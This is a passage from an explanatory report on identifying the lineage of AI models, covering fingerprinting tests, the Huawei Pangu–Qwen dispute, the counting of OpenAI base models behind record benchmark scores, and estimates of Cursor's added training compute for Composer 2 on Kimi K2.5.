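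On the larger of the two benchmarks, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, the test picks up slight similarities between models that merely had similar training. For example, two medical models may agree unusually often because both learned from medical text. The choice of controls matters even more. With four randomly chosen controls, precision on the larger benchmark fell below 10%, because a general-purpose model is a poor control for a specialised one.

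In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) reran this test to compare it with their own. They used 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models with up to 14 billion parameters, and measured accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Nikolić and colleagues' test scored 0.988 when every model received plain text, but only 0.556 when each received prompts in its recommended format. Chat models, unlike base models, expect special markers around a user's message, and this difference in format obscured the similarity between parent and derivative. An assessor who can reach a commercial model only through its chat interface will usually have to test it with formatted prompts, the harder of the two conditions.

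Stemma avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions. It selects questions to which the candidate parent confidently gives the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, and which an unrelated model tends to answer differently. A suspect that repeats many of these mistakes probably has the same origin. With 40 such questions, the method reached an AUC of 0.967 in the mixed-format comparison. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs as related, it detected 87.8% of related pairs, compared with 19.4% for Nikolić and colleagues' test.

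Zhang and colleagues' comparison is independent of Nikolić and colleagues, but they had a stake in the result because they were promoting their own method. They advise against basing an accusation on a score alone. Both teams assume that the suspect model's developer isn't trying to evade the test. Someone who knew that the questions came from a public set could train the model to answer them differently.

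The two kinds of evidence also rest on different definitions of related models. Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as related, while Zhu and colleagues would call them independent if no weights were copied. A high score based only on outputs therefore does not show whether the developer copied weights or trained on the other model's answers. Detecting such training is a separate problem with its own tests.

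Output tests are weaker still when there is no suspected source model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models by the probabilities they give to a single token of output. For 163 models with at least one relative in the collection, the most similar other model came from the same documented family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. The method is useful for suggesting candidates, but its top match would be wrong about two times in five.

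### Using the order of the training data

A developer that kept a record of its training data can test much more decisively whether another model was built from its own. Models retain recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and this pattern survives fine-tuning. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare it to a palimpsest, a manuscript in which older writing remains faintly visible under the new.

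The test needs a list of training examples in the order the parent model saw them, and the developer must have shuffled the data at random, which is common practice. The tester measures the probability that the suspect model gives to each example in a sample from the list. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so the tester can divide each probability by the one from an unrelated reference model. The tester then correlates the results with the examples' positions in the training order. A model that descends from the parent should give slightly higher probabilities to later examples.

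The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the parent's training run. Because the order of the parent's training data was random, an independent model can match it only by chance, even if it trained on exactly the same documents. Shared data therefore doesn't confound this test as it does other output tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models can behave more alike than a parent and its real derivative, but such models still have no correlation with each other's training order.

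The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With a correlation of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the result is about one standard deviation from zero, which could easily be chance. With a million examples, it is about ten standard deviations away, with a p-value below 10⁻²².

Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose developers published their training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small Pythia models, and the fine-tuning that obscured their origin had also made them much worse at predicting text. The trace can also survive extensive further pretraining. One OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after its first pass through the data, and the test still detected the order of that first pass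 with a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

The test also exposed an error in the documentation of a widely used research model. The name pythia-2.8b-deduped indicates that its developers trained it on the version of the dataset without duplicates, but traces of the training order in the model point to the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Reports and metadata can therefore be wrong even when nobody has an obvious reason to mislead.

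Kuditipudi and colleagues' test can also use ordinary text answers instead of exact probabilities, so in principle it works even when a model's weights are hidden. The main obstacle is undisclosed training data. Most developers of open-weight models keep theirs private for competitive or copyright reasons, so only the parent model's developer can run the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. An outside judge would want proof that the developer had fixed this order before the suspect model appeared, because anyone who could choose the order afterwards could manufacture a correlation.

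### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that it said it had trained from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Qwen2.5-14B, which was made by Alibaba, another Chinese company. The accusation mattered beyond copyright because a large model pretrained entirely on Ascend chips would be evidence that Chinese developers could train such models without Nvidia chips.

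Yoon, Chun and colleagues made the accusation in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025). For every layer of each model, they computed the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices. This gives four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled the curves and correlated the matching curves of different models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs in a comparison of twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

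Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had upcycled Qwen into a mixture of experts and trained it further. They cited a documented case in which Alibaba had done this to one of its own models and the curves had stayed similar. Pangu also resembled Qwen in its feed-forward layers, the other main part of the network. Its tokenizer was different, and they guessed that Huawei had replaced part of the vocabulary and started the new tokens' weights at random.

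zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese technology site TMTPost that Huawei's published code also contained a leftover notice reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, stating that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had important innovations in its architecture, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also acknowledged referring to other open-source code, but said it had followed the relevant standards. That would explain the copyright notice without any copying of weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

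The fingerprint is suggestive, but it is much weaker than the evidence against Miqu-70B, for example. A comparison of twelve models is too small to show how often independently trained models would reach a correlation of 0.927. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, only slightly below the figure for Pangu. The method also reduces each matrix of millions of weights to a single number, so two developers who chose a similar depth and training recipe might get similar curves without sharing any weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that methods based on such coarse summaries can fail to distinguish models in many cases.

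On the other side, all four curves and the feed-forward layers pointed the same way, and Huawei's denial did not explain why. Bin Adil and Aamir, who use the same kind of curve as one of four signals in modelDNA, assume that unrelated pairs score about 0.3 to 0.7 and derived ones above 0.9. But they take those ranges from HonestAGI's own paper, so this isn't independent confirmation. They also complain that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute.

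Both companies had published their weights, so a unit-by-unit comparison like Zhu and colleagues' would be a better test than the curves. Without such a result, an assessor should record Pangu's lineage as disputed and, if a count of independent base models depends on it, give the count both with and without Huawei.

### Descent without the amount of added training

Even a conclusive test would not fully settle how to describe Pangu. Huawei reported training the model on 13 trillion tokens. If that figure is accurate and Pangu did start from Qwen's weights, Huawei still carried out a very large training run, and calling the model a copy would be as misleading as saying it was trained from scratch.

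The p-value doesn't measure how much a developer added. Vicuna 1.5, a chat model, and Llemma, which had 750 billion tokens of further training, both have p-values against Llama 2 that are too small for the computer to store. The p-value shows how confident an assessor can be that two models share an origin, and it is just as small for a brief fine-tune as for months of work.

Weight similarity is a little more informative, since weights generally move further from the parent's as training continues. Bin Adil and Aamir use it to separate copies, fine-tunes and heavier derivatives, but their tool misclassified a fine-tune of Llama 2 as a compressed copy because training had barely changed the weights (their cosine similarity was still 0.9998). A small change in the weights can also greatly change what a model can do. Even after identifying the parent, the assessor needs token counts or a compute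 estimate to judge how much training the new developer contributed.

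## Telling new base models from updates at closed laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their best models, so outsiders cannot compare the weights to see whether two models share a base. Outsiders can test the models' outputs, but these tests cannot reliably distinguish a shared base model from shared training data.

Version names are not a reliable way to tell a new base model from an update. Companies choose names to sell products, and can give a new number to old weights that have had more reinforcement learning. Models with the same or similar names can also perform differently on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 and the October version, which has the same name, scored 134.3. Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between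 March and June 2025, and the second scored lower than the first. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 15 points below GPT-5.5.

### The clues and how they mislead

Company statements are the best evidence when they are specific. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Mythos. Statements about pretraining are usually vaguer. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which could describe either a new base model or lengthy further training of an old one. System cards, the safety documents that accompany a release, mostly cover behaviour and risk. Legal considerations may also influence companies' wording, since the EU generally treats a provider's further training of its own model as part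 of the same model.

A model's **knowledge cut-off** is the date its training data ends. The table gives the declared cut-offs and launch prices of OpenAI's recent flagship models.

| Model | Declared cut-off | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 30 September 2024 | $1.25 / $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 |
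| GPT-5.4 | 31 August 2025 | $2.50 / $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | $5 / $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | $10 / $50 |

A model's knowledge cutoff does not reliably show whether it has a new base. The cutoff moved forward eleven months between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which could reflect either a new pretraining run or continued pretraining of the existing base on recent text. Two models with the same cutoff may also have different bases, because a laboratory can pretrain again on the same data.

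A refreshed model may have two edges in its knowledge, one where the original data stopped and another where the refresh did. *LLMLagBench* looks for these edges by scoring answers to more than 1,700 questions spanning 2021 to 2025 and finding the dates at which accuracy shifts. For some models, these dates differ from the developer's declared cut-off by months or years. The edges are often blurred because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so a model has seen less text about the last few months before its cut-off than about earlier ones. Some models also refuse to answer when unsure, while others guess.

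**Price and speed** hint at size, because a larger model costs more to run. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, points out that Astra's price is the same as what Anthropic was charging for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. In November Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, and eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, according to TecAdmin. Matching a competitor explains those prices at least as well as model size does. GPT-5.4 cost more than GPT-5.3-Codex, but its context window was also more than twice as long. Speed is no more reliable. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 produces text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, but better chips or serving software could account for that without a new base model.

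**A new tokenizer** is fairly good evidence of a new base model, because a base model learns its vocabulary during pretraining. Outsiders can spot the change by sending the same text to two models and comparing the billed token counts. The change isn't proof, since a developer can also replace a parent model's tokenizer. An unchanged tokenizer is almost no evidence against a new base model, because laboratories often keep the same tokenizer for several generations.

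**Glitch tokens** are vocabulary entries that appeared so rarely in the training text that the model never learned their meaning and may respond to them with nonsense. Models that share a tokenizer but trained on different data have different glitch tokens, as Yuxi Li and colleagues (2024) showed for the Llama family. Two closed models that respond with nonsense to the same strings may therefore share a base. However, the two models may also come from separate runs on the same data, and later training can remove the nonsense responses, so neither a match nor a mismatch is decisive.

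Press reports can contain facts that no outside test would reveal. In December 2025 The Information reported on an OpenAI model codenamed Garlic. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said the company had solved key problems in pretraining while developing it. GPT-5.2 came out nine days later, and outsiders have never agreed on whether Garlic was GPT-5.2, one of its successors or a trial for GPT-5.5. Other accounts are too vague about the stage of training. In *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, a post on a software vendor's blog, Zeeb (2026) calls Astra OpenAI's largest training run, with more than 100,000 processors, but does not say how much of it was pretraining and how much was reinforcement learning.

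### OpenAI's figures for its base models

In November 2026 OpenAI released a much more direct kind of evidence. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave measurements of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure is log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next token of a text that the model has not seen:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

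Here n is the number of tokens in the text and each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8. Raising e to these powers gives 2.7, 2.5 and 2.2, so GPT-3.5's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

The test text comes from OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' log-perplexity in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still brings gains.

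A large drop in error on code between two models is good evidence that OpenAI did more than reinforcement learning. The cause could be a new pretraining run or continued pretraining, which could lower the error sharply if the added data were mostly code. Similar errors are also ambiguous, since two separate runs can produce equally good base models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, cautions that comparing error per token can mislead when models use different tokenizers. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average error of 0.90, and another splits it into 225 tokens with an average error of 1.00. Both have a total error of 225, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second looks worse per token. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would remove the problem.

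### From GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

In the table below, a claim is "confirmed" if OpenAI has stated it or published data that show it, "reported" if it comes from a press or second-hand account, and "inferred" if outsiders worked it out from the clues above.

| Model | Probable base | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | New | Confirmed |
| o1-preview, o1, o3 | GPT-4o's | Inferred |
| GPT-4.5 | New and much larger | Confirmed |
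| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o's, refreshed with newer text | Inferred |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | A newer base, or GPT-4o's again | Disputed |
| GPT-5.5 | New | Reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | New | Inferred |

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it said it had trained a new model on text, images and sound together. It has not said which base model it used to build the o-series, its first reasoning models. It says only that GPT-4 could use written-out reasoning productively, and that this led the company to train for it deliberately.

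The best outside evidence that GPT-5.1 still uses GPT-4o's base comes from members of an online forum, who asked each model about the deaths of people who had died in different months and plotted its accuracy by month. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have a similar dip in late 2023, which suggests that they share pretraining data ending around then. The three later models recover for the first half of 2024, which would fit a shared update trained on newer text. If that reading is right, OpenAI built its flagships on one pretraining run for eighteen months. The evidence is indirect, because the curves also depend on how readily each model gives a date.

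OpenAI presented GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a scaling-up of pretraining. On Mowshowitz's reading of the published figures, its base model is close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out fourteen months later. GPT-5 came out less than six months after GPT-4.5 and has a higher version number, but Epoch AI estimated that it had probably used less training compute in total. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, "speculative".

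The published loss figures support the estimate as far as pretraining goes, since Mowshowitz finds that loss stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the capabilities index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5, despite a smaller pretraining run, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a larger pretraining run.

### The dispute over GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4

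Forum analysts agree that GPT-5.5 is probably a new base model but disagree about the models just before it. One argues that OpenAI pretrained a somewhat larger model for GPT-5.2 and used it again for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 has a later cut-off and costs 40% more than GPT-5.1, and its accuracy curve lacks the dip in late 2023. By then, OpenAI may also have had enough newer Nvidia servers, with 1,400 gigabytes of fast memory instead of 640, to make a larger model practical. The analyst considers each argument weak but relies on the fact that they all support the same conclusion.

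Others reply that, according to leaks and general opinion, GPT-5.5 is the first new pretraining run since GPT-4o to become a flagship model. On this view, the releases in between appear to come from further reinforcement learning on the GPT-4o base, with steady gains and occasional regressions.

A separate argument is that laboratories should pretrain much more often, perhaps every two to six months, because a more efficient model is cheaper to serve. Its author supposes that OpenAI spends $6 billion a year on running models, half of it on GPT-5, or $250 million a month. If the cost of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, a replacement three months later could be about 40% cheaper to run, saving $100 million a month. A new base model costing less than that would pay for itself within a month.

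The author has low confidence in the argument and accepts that costs may fall only threefold a year. The replacement would then be about 24% cheaper, and the monthly saving would drop to $60 million. The calculation also leaves out staff time and the work of repeating post-training on a new base, which often makes some abilities worse at first. Another commenter objects that much of the fall in cost comes from better post-training and newer servers, neither of which requires a new base.

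OpenAI's later figures don't fit either of the main accounts neatly. Mowshowitz sees the improvement beginning with GPT-5.3, and Cotra and colleagues found a break in February 2026, the month GPT-5.3-Codex came out. If GPT-5.2 was a new and larger base, it was hardly better than GPT-4 at predicting OpenAI's code. If GPT-5.3-Codex came from the same run as GPT-5.2, something after that run must have lowered the error.

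Continued pretraining would reconcile the two. Before OpenAI published its figures, the analyst who groups the three models together had suggested that the company redid this stage for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex would then be a derivative of GPT-5.2's base with substantial added training, rather like Kimi K2.5. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

Test scores can't resolve the dispute. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 gained 3.7 points on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3-Codex gained 2.9 on GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 gained 2.2 on GPT-5.4. The last gain is the smallest, though nearly everyone attributes it to a new base model. The same forum analyst says OpenAI may release a new base model after just enough reinforcement learning to beat its predecessor, then do more in later versions. That would make scores rise smoothly whether or not the base model had changed.

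A forum commenter recalls OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying in an interview that he thinks of GPT-5.5 as a new pretraining run. The commenter found the phrasing suspicious and wondered whether Brockman meant a very large amount of reinforcement learning, though few others doubt that he meant it literally.

GPT-6 Astra launched with a statement about pretraining, it costs more than GPT-5.5, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists its knowledge cut-off as April 2026. Each of these facts could have another explanation, but together they make a new base model more likely than not.

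### Counting the base models behind record scores

Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 contain 23 models, from GPT-4 onwards, that scored higher than every model released on an earlier day. OpenAI made 18 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. Several were released on the same day as another of the 23, and counting only the best from each day leaves 18 models, or 17 changes of lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also gives 17 changes, based on an earlier edition of the index, and a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

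Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra followed in September, bringing the total to 26, with 19 from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and two from Google.

Five of the 26 models are Pro versions of o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. They probably have the same weights as the standard models and use more computation for each answer, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed this for every one. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. Removing the Pro versions and Mythos 5.1 leaves 20 models, which the table groups by probable base.

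| Record-setters | Fewest bases | Most bases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, o3, GPT-5 | 1 | 2 |
| o1-mini, o4-mini | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0 (GPT-4o's again) | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 2 |
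| **Total** | **10** | **16** |

The 26 records probably rest on 10 to 16 base models, and OpenAI's 19 on 5 to 10. The high column assumes that GPT-5 has its own base, in case the forum test is wrong, and that GPT-5.2 doesn't share a base with its two successors. The low column assumes that the two mini models share a small base that OpenAI didn't prune from a larger one. Counting separate bases for the two Google models is a guess based on the change of generation. These limits are plausible but not strict, because every release could in principle have had its own pretraining run.

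The effective number of sources, the measure used earlier for the invented top ten, depends heavily on the disputed grouping of GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. With the Pro versions and Mythos 5.1 put back beside their siblings, the number is about 4 in the low grouping, which assigns 12 of the 26 records to GPT-4o's base, and about 11 in the high grouping, where no base has more than five records.

Removing the Pro versions also lowers the score other models need to set a record. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98 in February 2026 and missed the record because GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 155.07. Without GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 would join the list and add at most one base model.

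Margins this small can reverse from one edition of the index to the next. In Epoch AI's earlier table, Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro, while Claude Fable 5, which set a record in the September data, fell just short of GPT-5.5 Pro. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains how Epoch AI has since changed the statistical method behind the index. Anyone extending the count should recompute the whole list from one edition, which the three September additions here do not allow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a further record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Mythos 5.2 shares that model's base, so counting it as well would not add a new base model to the list.

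Shared bases also affect the trend that Epoch AI fits to these records. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI fits the faster trend to 13 models, but between three and eight of them may descend from GPT-4o's base, so the trend has fewer than 13 independent observations.

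Progress on the index also sped up seventeen months before progress in OpenAI's base models did. From September 2024 to February 2026, OpenAI repeatedly set records while its base models, except for GPT-4.5, barely improved at predicting the company's code. A forecaster who used the rate of new records to estimate the pace of pretraining would have wrongly concluded that pretraining had already accelerated.

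## Measuring how much training was added to an inherited model

Outsiders can rarely tell how much training a closed laboratory put into an update of its own model. They have a better chance when a company builds on another developer's open-weight model, because that developer has often published token counts for the original training. It is harder to find out how much training the company added, and whether it counted the original training and its own in the same way.

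### Expressing the added training as a ratio or a share

Inherited compute, B, is the training that produced the weights the new developer started from. Added compute, M, is the training the new developer then carried out. The ratio M/B compares the two directly, while M/(M + B) gives the new developer's share of the total. If s is the share, then

M/B = s / (1 − s)

A share of 50% corresponds to a ratio of 1, 75% to 3, 85% to about 5.7 and 90% to 9. Rounding matters more at the top of this range. A company that claims "about three quarters" might mean anything from 70% to 80%, which is a ratio between 2.3 and 4. The two measures are also easy to confuse. The EU's threshold of one-third, for example, is a ratio and corresponds to a share of 25%.

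To estimate B, an assessor traces the weights back through the lineage and adds up every training run that changed them. Trial runs whose weights the developer discarded don't count, even if the developer learned something useful from them. M likewise excludes a company's experiments on other models. For instance, according to its technical report, Cursor tested its continued-pretraining recipe on a smaller Qwen model and compared three possible parents before choosing Kimi K2.5. Those tests used compute but didn't change Composer 2's weights.

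If the derivative has as many active parameters as its parent, and both developers used ordinary next-token training, the N in C = 6ND cancels out and M/B is the number of added tokens divided by the number of inherited ones. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Llemma's training added about 200 billion tokens to Code Llama's 2.5 trillion (Llama 2's 2 trillion plus about 500 billion more), so its ratio is 0.08.

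The factor of six is too high for LoRA and similar methods. They freeze the original weights, which avoids nearly all of the two operations per weight used to calculate how each weight should change, so training takes about 4N operations per token.

### Counting the compute in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts before it learns from them. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2N operations, while learning from it takes the usual 6N. The total is therefore

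M ≈ 2NG + 6NT

where G is the number of tokens the model generates during training and T is the number the developer trains it on.

Suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters generates 1 trillion tokens, and its developer discards the less useful attempts and trains on the remaining 400 billion tokens. Generation takes 6.4 × 10²² FLOP and training takes 7.7 × 10²², for a total of 1.4 × 10²³. Counting only the tokens used for training would miss 45% of the compute.

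The gap between G and T varies. Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same prompt twice, and it kept attempts that ran past the maximum length, which some developers exclude. T should therefore have been close to G, and the compute about 8N per token.

G and T were probably very different during one stage of Kimi K2.5's training. In that stage, Moonshot trained the model as an orchestrator that splits a task among sub-agents working in parallel. According to Kimi Team, the sub-agents ran on fixed earlier checkpoints, and only the orchestrator was trained. The sub-agents' text therefore counts toward G but not T. If the sub-agents wrote 20 tokens for each one the orchestrator wrote, and all the models were the same size, generating the 21 tokens would take 42N operations and training on the orchestrator's one token would take 6N. Counting only the training would then capture an eighth of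 the total. Moonshot also started with smaller sub-agents and moved to larger ones, so a careful count would need a different N for each size.

A coding model also processes a lot of text that it didn't generate, such as source files and command output. This takes about 2N operations per token during the attempt, and the text usually passes through the model again during learning. A developer's figure for "generated tokens" may not include this text.

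The formula also ignores attention, which takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) explains that Moonshot gave the model 64 attention heads because doubling them would have raised the operations needed at a length of 128,000 tokens by 83%. That implies the 64 heads account for roughly 83% of the operations at this length, so the 2N rule would understate the computation nearly sixfold. The error is small for pretraining, which mostly uses short sequences, but Composer's attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

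### Why two developers can report different totals

Even with perfect records, developers could disagree about what belongs in M. Moonshot uses a second model to grade some of K2.5's answers, and running the grader takes compute without changing its weights. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint where an attempt had gone wrong, ran the model again with the hint, and trained the model to behave that way without it. Each hint required extra forward passes. Cursor also used agents to create training tasks, for example by deleting a feature from a program so that Composer could learn to rebuild it. One developer might count all of this as training, while another might count it as data preparation.

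The estimate also depends on how compute is measured. A developer can count operations or start from its hardware, multiplying processor-hours by each processor's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed it achieved. Epoch AI applies both methods to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Meta used 1,720,320 processor-hours, which at 40% of peak speed comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting operations with the formula 6ND gives 8.4 × 10²³, about 9% more. The close agreement is reassuring for pretraining, but the 40% is an assumption.

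Reinforcement learning makes the hardware method less reliable. The model generates each attempt one token at a time, and the processors spend much of that time waiting for data from memory, so they achieve a smaller fraction of their peak speed. Applying a pretraining fraction such as 40% to the whole run would overstate M. Cursor's run also used 4-bit arithmetic in parts of the forward pass and 8-bit arithmetic in the backward pass, and processors have different peak speeds for each.

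A developer might also compare processor-hours without converting them to operations. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on Nvidia H800 processors, while Cursor did its continued pretraining on the much newer B300. A B300 does more training per hour, so this comparison would make Cursor's share look smaller than it was. Slow generation would have the opposite effect. Comparing spending would include other costs, such as the ordinary servers on which Cursor ran hundreds of thousands of simulated coding environments.

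### Composer 2 and the missing name

Cursor's claims about Composer show how much depends on these choices. The company launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as "frontier-level coding intelligence" and did not name a parent model. VentureBeat reports that within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a local proxy server and found the name of the model it requested, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317". Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again, but Fynn's post had already spread widely and eventually reached 2.6 million views.

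Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed within hours that Kimi K2.5 was the base model, and co-founder Aman Sanger said that not mentioning it at launch had been a mistake. On 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Moonshot described Cursor's work as continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training", and said that Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

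Cursor has been open about the parent model since then. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush names Kimi K2.5 and thanks the team behind it. Cursor also named Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2.5.

Robinson disputed the word "just". He said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the parent and the rest from Cursor's own training, which would make M/B about 3. VentureBeat also mentions a "4x scale-up" in training compute. This matches Robinson's figure if it means that the total was four times the parent's compute. If it means that Cursor added four times the parent's compute, Cursor's share would be 80% rather than about 75%.

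Robinson gave a fraction but no FLOP count or method. Cursor had records of its own training, but Moonshot had trained the parent model, so Cursor either estimated the parent's training compute (B) or got it from Moonshot. An outsider can at least estimate B independently.

### Estimating what Cursor inherited

Moonshot has published token counts for the main stages. *Kimi K2* reports that K2 was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens and has 32.6 billion active parameters. The later report on K2.5 gives rounded figures of 15 trillion and 32 billion.

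| Stage | Tokens | Compute by 6ND (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2: pretraining | 15.5 trillion | 3.03 |
| Kimi K2.5: image encoder alone | 1 trillion | 0.002 |
| Kimi K2.5: text and images together | 15 trillion | 2.93 |
| Kimi K2.5: long documents and video | 0.7 trillion | 0.14 |
| **Total** | | **6.10** |

The image encoder uses very little compute because it has only about 400 million weights. The formula understates the compute for the last stage, which used sequences of up to 262,144 tokens, but that stage accounted for only about 2% of the tokens that went through the language model.

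The two counts of roughly 15 trillion tokens come from separate training runs. K2.5's training started from K2's weights, so Cursor inherited the training from both runs, and B has to include both.

B should also include K2.5's post-training, because Moonshot published the post-trained checkpoint and Composer 2 started from K2.5. Moonshot hasn't given a usable compute figure for this stage. The true B is therefore above 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps slightly or perhaps substantially, since the stage included reinforcement learning on text, images and groups of agents. K2's post-training doesn't belong in B if, as Kimi Team's description suggests, K2.5 was built on K2's base model.

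It isn't clear whether Robinson's figure of a quarter referred to the whole lineage or only to the stages that turned K2 into K2.5, which total about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The first reading implies twice as much training by Cursor as the second.

| Model | Claimed M/B | M if B is K2.5's stages only | M if B is the whole lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | about 3 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5 | about 5.7 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |

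If Cursor did leave out K2's training run, its share of the lineage's total training compute would be smaller than it claimed. For Composer 2, Cursor would have added 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to an inherited 6.1 × 10²⁴, a ratio of 1.5, which makes its share 60% instead of 75%. For Composer 2.5, the share would be 74% instead of 85%.

### Is the claim plausible?

A ratio of 3 implies a surprising amount of text, well beyond the 31 trillion tokens Moonshot used for K2 and K2.5 together. Composer 2 has the same number of active parameters as its parent, so with continued pretraining alone, Cursor would have needed three times as many tokens, or about 94 trillion. With reinforcement learning alone, at 8N per token, it would have needed about 70 trillion.

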